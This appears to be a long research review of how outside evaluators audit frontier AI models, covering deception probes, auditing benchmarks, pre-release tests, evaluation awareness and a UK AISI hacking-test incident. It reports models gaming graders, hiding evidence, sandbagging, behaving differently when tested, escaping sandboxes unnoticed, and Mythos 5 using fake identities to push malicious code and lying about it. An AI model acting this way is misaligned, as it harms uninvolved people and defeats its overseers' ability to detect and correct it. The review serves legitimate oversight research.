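With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe scored 0.570 with word probabilities and 0.492, no better than guessing, with every hidden layer. On average, more training transcripts also made the probes with hidden layers slightly worse on new lies. The probes had probably learned what a model's activations look like when it has an instruction to lie, which is only part of lying. An auditor looking for unplanned deception has no labelled examples of it to train on, so the score on new lies is more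 relevant.

### How much activations add to the text

An evaluator who already uses a capable language model to read transcripts needs to know how much probes would add. One measure is the black-to-white boost, which *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines as the gain when a monitor sees the probe's scores as well as the text. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim proposed the measure and, according to Goyal and colleagues, found that white-box deception detectors only weakly outperformed black-box ones.

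In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained much stronger probes on about 163,000 transcripts, and the gap between probes and monitors that read the agents' actions was still small. The researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a secret harmful one as well. On two sets of these tasks, the best probes scored 0.987 and 0.980, and the best monitors scored 0.977 and 0.976.

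When false alarms were kept rare, the difference was larger than these averages show. A monitor that raises too many is useless, so Hollinsworth and colleagues also set each detector to flag only 1% of innocent steps. On the largest Qwen model, the best probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than the text monitor did. But the text monitors could not read the agents' reasoning, which some evaluators receive, and reading it might well have closed much of the gap.

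An auditor can't use text to tell an honest model from a lying one when both would write the same thing. Hollinsworth and colleagues took two models that both denied having a particular hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. Without the models' reasoning, the transcripts looked alike, but a probe separated the true denial from the false one with a score of 0.995. This is the best evidence that white-box access can reveal something that no amount of conversation would.

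Full white-box access may not be necessary, however. Across eight models with hidden goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues' most flexible probe had a median score of 0.908. A much simpler method had a median of 0.913. An evaluator with grey-box access could use it by asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

One of the eight models steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with users of its free version. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free user asked. The model may in some sense not have had the goal while serving free users. An evaluator who tested only the free version would have found nothing, even with access to all the activations.

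Results from the UK AI Security Institute four months earlier were much more discouraging. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four lie detectors. When a prompt told models to lie, the three detectors that did not read the chain of thought had a median accuracy of 81% to 85%, where guessing would score 50%. On 13 models with trained-in secrets, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The fourth detector, a language model that read the chain of thought, reached 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen secrets that showed up there.

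Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of these models and did far better on most of them, which suggests that lie detectors are improving quickly. They kept only the lies that a monitor could recognise from the reasoning. This made their labels more reliable but may have left out the harder cases.

### Benchmarks of auditing tools

AuditBench compares a wider range of auditing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

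With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools that used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the target. One of them, which had the target continue raw text instead of chatting, raised success to 58.0%. White-box tools did worse, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit and slightly lowering it on those with the strongest training against confession.

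One behaviour shows why the black-box tools worked. Some models gave only positive feedback to anyone who seemed to be a researcher at Anthropic. No white-box tool helped the agent notice this. But when a black-box tool made the models write the user's side of the conversation, they invented users from Anthropic, which suggested what to test. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

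This seems promising for outsiders, although a chat window doesn't let customers write the user's turn or drop the chat format. A company could offer both options without revealing any weights. On the hardest models, no tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The agent sometimes had the right evidence and failed to use it. In a model that faked solutions by hard-coding the answers to tests, sparse autoencoders found features about programming problems, yet the agent asked general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, might do better. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that current tools for reading a model's internals still give auditing agents no clear gains.

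In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate how much an auditor gains from access to a model's internals. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Some models explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, the best white-box tools raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several well-known ones gave no reliable benefit.

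They also proved a limit on what any such tool can add. If *I* is the information (in nats) that the tool's output carries about the model's decision, beyond what the auditor already has from the examples and the explanation, the best possible gain in accuracy is at most

√(*I*/2).

If the model has already explained its rule fully and truthfully, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help. White-box access is therefore most useful when a model misleads its auditors, which is also when a regulator would most want it.

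Damage to the models may have affected these results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many of the Pando models reasoned less naturally and held conversations less well than the original model. When they retrained 80 of them by another method, the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model is likely to produce based on an intermediate stage of its processing, tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Pando may therefore understate how well the logit lens would work on an undamaged model.

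### From planted aims to unplanned ones

It is unclear whether planted behaviours are easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, so an aim that emerged gradually over a long training run might be harder to spot. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their sandbagging models were harder to detect than models that sandbag on their own would be. The red team trained the underperformance in directly, so the models never had to reason about it, whereas a model that decided to sandbag might reveal this in its chain of thought.

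A planted model may also not be lying. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. A model that has learned to deny a goal by reflex has no belief for a lie detector to find, so if the detector fails on that model, the fault may lie with the test.

Fewer studies test lies that no researcher planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) tested lie detectors on censored Chinese models. Asking a censored model to judge its own answers worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them, and simple probes did about as well for less money. These results are encouraging for black-box auditors, but the developers trained these models to censor, so somebody still intended the lies.

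Most of the unplanned misbehaviour that outsiders have found in leading models, such as o3's invented actions and the cheating by agents in Gray Swan's tests, was visible in what the models wrote or did. The experiments suggest that a good black-box audit misses fairly little of such behaviour that an audit with more access would catch. But outsiders with black-box access could hardly have found any other kind, so these cases are poor evidence of how much misbehaviour stays hidden.

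False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real audit than in these experiments, where lies are common. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe for the two identical denials caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest answers. If only one denial in a thousand were a lie, then in 100,000 denials the probe would flag 94 lies and about 3,000 honest answers, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) notes that simple deception probes also tend to flag harmless fiction and role-play. Investigators could use a probe to decide where to look, but a rule that stopped training at every alarm would stop it too often.

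None of these experiments varied access to reward settings, training logs or staff. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documents and logs to their grid, but that would require a new kind of test, in which researchers plant an accident in a training run and give only some auditors the records of it.

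## Tests before release by Apollo Research and METR

In a pre-release test, the developer decides how much time the evaluator has and what the evaluator can see, whereas researchers made those decisions in the auditing experiments. The developer usually also reviews what the evaluator publishes. The results often reach the public as a few paragraphs in the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model.

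### From the contract to the system card

Before testing an unreleased model, an evaluator signs a contract that requires confidentiality. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements. By default, evaluators get a model that OpenAI intends to release. If a test requires more, OpenAI may also provide a version with fewer safeguards, the raw chain of thought, or some of its internal results. The evaluator usually works through an API and often tests a checkpoint that differs somewhat from the released version.

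Apollo gives the model a simulated job in which deception or sabotage would help it reach a goal. The model may have a chance to switch off oversight, alter data or copy itself elsewhere, and Apollo then asks it what it did. METR mostly gives models long software and research tasks.

Neither Apollo Research nor METR gets much time to test a model before release. METR complained in April 2025 that it had had little time to test o3, and in September 2026 it had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

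The evaluator then drafts a summary and sends it to the company. OpenAI must approve the text in writing, and says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy review is more worrying, because a company and an evaluator can honestly disagree about whether a model deceived anyone.

The published excerpts also define confidential information to include the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the time the evaluator wants to publish, and each checkpoint counts separately. If Apollo caught a checkpoint sabotaging its work, and OpenAI then retrained the model and released a better-behaved version, Apollo would still need permission to describe the sabotage because OpenAI never released that checkpoint. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the finding would be too late to affect any decision about the model.

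Companies sometimes publish unflattering results. In May 2025 Apollo reported that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Anthropic included the assessment in its system card, but publishing it did not oblige the company to stop anything.

The material removed after a company's review can be fairly minor. According to Sato, who works at METR, the cuts that followed OpenAI's review of METR's report on GPT-5 included details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato is probably right, but a reader who wanted to check METR's interpretation of the model's reasoning would have needed the longer extracts.

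Some experiments are too large for an outside evaluator to run. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, its staff trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. OpenAI invited outsiders to review the methods and results over several weeks rather than repeat the work, and it changed its procedure in response to their comments. Outsiders can therefore check evidence they could not have produced, if the company has done the experiment and is willing to show it.

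### Apollo declines to assess Claude Opus 4.6

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access.

Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6. But the model often said that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo judged that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo's page listing its pre-release work, states that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment of the model.

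Apollo's refusal was more useful than a reassuring paragraph would have been. Apollo could have truthfully reported that it had found nothing egregious, but many readers would have taken that as a pass. The refusal did not stop the release, and neither would a halt trigger that required a finding of misalignment, because Apollo had none to report.

Anthropic could at least partly measure the obstacle that ended Apollo's assessment, because it could run one of the experiments that Apollo lacked. Its staff found a pattern in the model's activations associated with being in a test and suppressed it. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, at a rate above the normal rate for Claude Opus 4.5 but below that for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing a pattern requires control over the model's activations, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no evaluator that had received full activations of a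 closed model by that January.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened them. METR also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that those tests had missed, despite Anthropic's white-box access to the model, and suspected that there might be more.

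### GPT-5.6 Sol

Apollo and METR both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in the summer of 2026. For its part of the work, METR (2026) received:

- the final checkpoint, and a version without the usual safeguards;
- the raw chain of thought;
- a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents;
- OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

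The estimate therefore depended on what METR did with the runs that involved cheating.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

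METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research based on the general trend in AI abilities and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied.

METR was testing abilities, and its evidence about misalignment was largely a by-product. Its staff saw the cheating themselves, and OpenAI told them about incidents inside the company. In some of these, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

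METR found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI was detecting and reporting overt misbehaviour, it would probably also notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring of its internal agents, its willingness to share incidents, and its policy of not training against the chain of thought.

The argument is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly, but it weakens as models get better at hiding what they do. A company that catches many clumsy attempts may still miss the skilful ones. METR acknowledged that it might be *more* concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. In its view, a traditional pre-release test cannot distinguish a real decline in misbehaviour from better concealment, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

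METR also warned the public not to treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight. It explained that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report, and that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. The two organisations had an informal understanding that the review would cover only confidentiality, and METR changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI might not keep to such an understanding if a finding would make it lose months of training.

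Apollo Research tested for misalignment more directly, comparing Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints on strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. It found no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with.

This is a weaker assurance than Apollo could give a few months earlier. In December 2025 it judged GPT-5.2 unlikely to be capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. In February 2026 it found that GPT-5.3-Codex scored near-perfectly on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research and outperformed people. In its published summaries for the next three OpenAI models, Apollo compared them with earlier models and did not claim that they were incapable of such harm. Once a model is capable of such harm, the case for its safety depends on whether it would cause it, which is what evaluation awareness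 makes hardest to test.

Comparisons with recent models can also hide a gradual worsening. Suppose that each new model schemes 20% more often than the last and that the tests cannot detect so small a difference. After five releases, the rate would be about 2.5 times the original, but evaluators would have reported no substantial increase each time. Comparing each model with several older ones, as Apollo does, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

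Apollo has since signed a contract to work inside OpenAI, which may give it a better basis for such judgments.

### Claude Opus 5.5

METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was narrower. METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's staff had API access for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and another tested conceptual reasoning.

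METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording in the system card.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and that AI has not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. It adds that external testing was "consistent with this determination". That may well be accurate, but METR's test gives the determination only modest support, because METR had stated that it was not trying to verify whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's policy thresholds.

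METR also did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and another evaluator, Frontier Design, as having tested the model before release. The next sentence reports that Opus 5.5 did better than any earlier model on Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test. A reader could easily assume that METR had confirmed this result, but the test was Anthropic's own. METR's pre-release test of Opus 5.5 therefore could not replace a self-report as evidence about misalignment.

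### Why evaluation awareness weakens a clean result

A test of misalignment is supposed to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use. If the model behaves well only because the situation looks like a test, the prediction fails. The model may have learned in training that some situations look like tests and that graders reward certain behaviour in them, without having any elaborate plan to deceive.

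Awareness of this kind has grown quickly. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research described a rise from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning. Hobbhahn also described models searching for files with names like "grader.py". In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had yet observed.

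The best evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test comes from an experiment that Apollo and OpenAI ran on o3, described in Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). The researchers edited the model's reasoning and let it continue. When they removed passages in which o3 had suspected a test, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that lacked them, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who measured only the unedited runs, with their 13.2% rate, would have underestimated the rate of covert actions by nearly half.

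Outsiders with ordinary accounts can sometimes partly measure how a model's behaviour changes when it believes it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. This was quick, tentative work on one task, and the added line may have hinted at what the user wanted. Customers also have no reliable way to do the reverse and convince a suspicious model that it is not being tested.

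Evaluators also cannot rely on the model to say when it suspects a test. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have wrongly concluded that awareness was falling.

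### The UK institute's 96% figure

In December 2026 the UK's AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which concerns whether a monitor could catch a model doing something undesirable. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make such detection possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

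In 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

The institute counted runs in which the model considered whether it was in a test, even if it did not conclude that it was or behave differently as a result. The figure also comes from a single test, and a model might consider the same question quite often in ordinary work. The 96% figure therefore does not measure how much of the model's good behaviour was an act.

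Anthropic's own measure for Mythos 5.2 is stricter. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations examined each transcript from Anthropic's behavioural audit. A judge then scored whether the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice. This happened in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic did not estimate how the model's choices changed, or by how much. The results would look too good if the model became more careful when it recognised a test, and too bad if it took more risks because nothing was real.

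Other results from the UK institute suggest that suspicion will become harder to observe. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could solve problems of about six minutes at most. A model that can do this could probably also recognise a test without writing that down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

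In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. A model code-named DERWENT escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts. The institute did not disclose which company had made DERWENT, so readers cannot ask the developer about it.

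### How many runs a clean result needs

A simple illustration shows how much evidence awareness can destroy. Suppose that a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is about 10% with 1,000 runs and 95% with 30,000 runs. So 30,000 runs without it would be fairly good evidence that the model does not behave this way.

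Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of runs and never misbehaves in those. In the other 4%, it still misbehaves once in 10,000 runs. Only about 1,200 of the 30,000 runs could then show the misbehaviour, and the chance of seeing it falls to about 11%. To get back to 95%, the evaluator would need 750,000 runs.

This changes what an evaluator should believe just as much. An evaluator who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has this habit should lower that to about 5% after 30,000 clean runs in which the model suspected nothing. If only 4% of the runs counted, the same result would lower it only to 47%.

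The 96% here comes from the UK institute's figure, and the assumption that suspicion always prevents misbehaviour is much stronger than anything the institute found. In the o3 experiment, for example, suspicion reduced covert actions without eliminating them. But the example shows why more time alone would not have fixed Apollo's assessment of Opus 4.6. Lowering the model's suspicion helps an evaluator far more than running the same tests for longer.

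### Apollo's case for white-box access

In May 2026 Apollo Research, working with AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing, argued that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box test. Apollo asked for, at a minimum, access to the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards, as well as the ability to fine-tune the model.

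Examining a model's activations is useful because the model may recognise a test without writing this down. When Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview, 0.8% of cases showed awareness in the text, while tools that read the activations found unspoken awareness in 6.5%. In later work, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into ordinary words, and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. The figures for unspoken awareness depend on the tools being right, and a tool may indicate awareness because a scenario looks like a test, even when the model has not recognised it as one.

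Apollo also asked for steerable endpoints, which would let an evaluator send prompts to the model as usual and have the company suppress the activation patterns associated with being in a test. Apollo could then repeat the experiment that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that suppression substantially reduced Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness of being tested during a test of whether it would resort to blackmail, but that the level remained fairly high.

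Companies have real reasons to be cautious. A competitor that obtained a model's raw reasoning could train its own model on it, and activations reveal something about a model's design. Anyone who stole access to a version without safeguards could use it to cause harm. OpenAI requires strict security for such access, and its agreements keep trade secrets confidential for as long as they remain secret. METR thinks developers can reasonably check reports for sensitive technical details.

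Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The consequences could have been much worse if the stolen key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

Apollo Research replied that evaluators can have deeper access without compromising security if they work in protected, isolated environments, but it left the technical details for researchers to work out. At the time, this was more a proposal for meeting the objection than a demonstration that anyone could.

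The objection is much stronger against handing over weights, which would put a company's most valuable asset at risk, than against offering a steerable endpoint, which keeps the weights and activations on the company's servers and returns only text. A company that already allows API testing would expose little more by offering one. The evaluator would have to trust that the company had suppressed the right pattern, and Goyal and colleagues' manipulation experiment suggests that outputs alone may not reveal a dishonest substitution. Still, the endpoint would have helped with the problem that stopped Apollo in January, at fairly low risk to Anthropic's secrets.

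Apollo also proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what a company's own evaluators used, unless the company can show that they don't need it. This parity rule would have covered Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had already done the suppression experiment. But a company that never built the tools for such an experiment would not have to provide them, so companies that had looked less carefully for misalignment would have to give outside evaluators less access.

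## Government institutes: a finding in Britain, a refused model, and unpublished results in the United States

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute was measuring AI agents' hacking ability, and one of the agents it was testing attacked a real software project. The institute's investigation produced some of the most detailed evidence of misalignment that any outsider has published, although it had not been looking for misalignment.

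### An attack on a real software project

In the test, an agent had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, and retrieve a protected piece of data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had deployed in June, and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking, to measure the most that the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot get this configuration.

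In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted routes and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it then concluded that the target network was getting software from GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and searched there for related projects. It chose one whose maintainer had no connection to the test. It used proxy services and Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get past GitHub's sign-up checks and open an account. It then submitted a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) containing malicious code. This was an attempted supply-chain attack, which reaches its target through software the target installs.

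An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model posted reassurances under a false identity, described the problem as an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never accepted the change, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through the Tor network. Staff found the pull request and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July, so they went undetected for up to three days. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation while it ran, and an agent that did the same things over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

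Staff then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that review code.

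The test itself was partly to blame. In some runs, the instructions mistakenly barred agents from a network they needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it had those instructions. The institute had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access) because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. It did have some warning that agents would break rules. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records that on 21 July the institute had published a finding of cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

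A company facing a halt could therefore argue, fairly plausibly, that a nearly impossible task on an open network had provoked the behaviour. But that would not explain the runs in which agents took unsanctioned actions despite having the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

The institute published its report on 4 August, a week after the alarm, and included its own mistakes. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) includes Anthropic's first statement, which focused on the test and called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October the company was harsher about its model, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes it describing the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty".

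### What the replays showed

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". If it sincerely believed they were characters in the exercise, it made a bad mistake but did not knowingly attack real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, summarises the institute's attempt to find out whether it believed this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

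Their method relied on compaction. An agent on a long task eventually produces more text than it can keep in view, so the software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. From there they did one of two things:

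- They let the model carry on for up to 50 turns, while another AI model made up realistic results for its actions, so that nothing reached the real internet.
- They stopped and asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is high when the instructions explicitly prohibit the attack.

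The institute thinks that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, tending to reach whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. The most common, in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. Another was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. All the invalid arguments favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated.

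That one-sidedness is fairly weak evidence of motivated reasoning, because a model that sincerely but wrongly believed it was in a simulation would also give one-sided reasons. The gap between the model's answers and its actions is stronger evidence, since a sincere mistake should disappear once the model can state the truth. But the gap could also arise because a direct question makes a model consider harm, while a model focused on a task may never consider it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with attacks contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Some apparent motivated reasoning may therefore be a failure to think about the victim at all, which is also dangerous but would probably need a different remedy.

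The size of the gap also depends on which question the researchers asked. Six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said a real person would be harmed. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for just three models, all Anthropic's.

Developers' own monitoring can miss this kind of behaviour. Anthropic had found a similar incident in its own tests and concluded that its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5. The model's reasoning presented the attack as legitimate, and the monitor would have classified it that way. The British institute's alarm worked because it responded to network traffic, which did not depend on what the model wrote.

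### From one incident to 100 scenarios

One bad run under unusual conditions would be a poor basis for stopping a company's training, so the institute built 100 simulated hacking challenges. In each, a model had already failed several times and could attack an unrelated third party. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to that third party, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it did not try.

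| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
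| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained because it predicted the attack would fail. A more capable model with the same tendencies might attempt it. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because in 153 of its 200 runs it reached its text limit before the scenario ended.

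GPT-6 Astra's 32% result is hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely because it believed nothing was real. However, its instructions did not permit the attack, and in the July incident Mythos 5 had just as readily called real people simulated. The institute recommends that evaluators treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment even when the model mentions a simulation.

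The institute and the company agree that newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved alignment training may have contributed, while the institute cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. The newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs.

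Some arithmetic shows how far suspicion would have to go to explain the whole improvement. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 whenever it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test. If *a* is the share of runs in which it suspected one, then

0.6 × (1 − *a*) = 0.003,

so *a* would have to be 99.5%. The 0.3% represents a single run, but even allowing for that, *a* would have to be about 97%. Suspicion that widespread is possible, though it would have to be nearly universal, so better training probably explains at least part of the improvement. A developer can check this more directly by suppressing the model's awareness and running the scenarios again, as Anthropic had done in its tests of Opus 4.6.

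### What the institute could not find out alone

The institute held the transcripts from July and knew which people in them were real. That was enough to establish what had happened, and Anthropic could not have kept it secret. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyses the institute's own test runs. A small number of researchers at each organisation read the full transcripts under agreed terms, and a larger group read redacted versions. The institute also shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

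The October investigation needed the company's cooperation in a way the August report did not. Järviniemi and colleagues ran every model with its cyber classifiers off and used full chains of thought, which they considered crucial to understanding the incident. For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, they had full reasoning in 100 of the 600 runs and only summaries in the rest. If the developers had withdrawn this access in August, the public would still have learned that Mythos 5 attacked a real project, but much less about whether the model had reason to think the maintainer was simulated.

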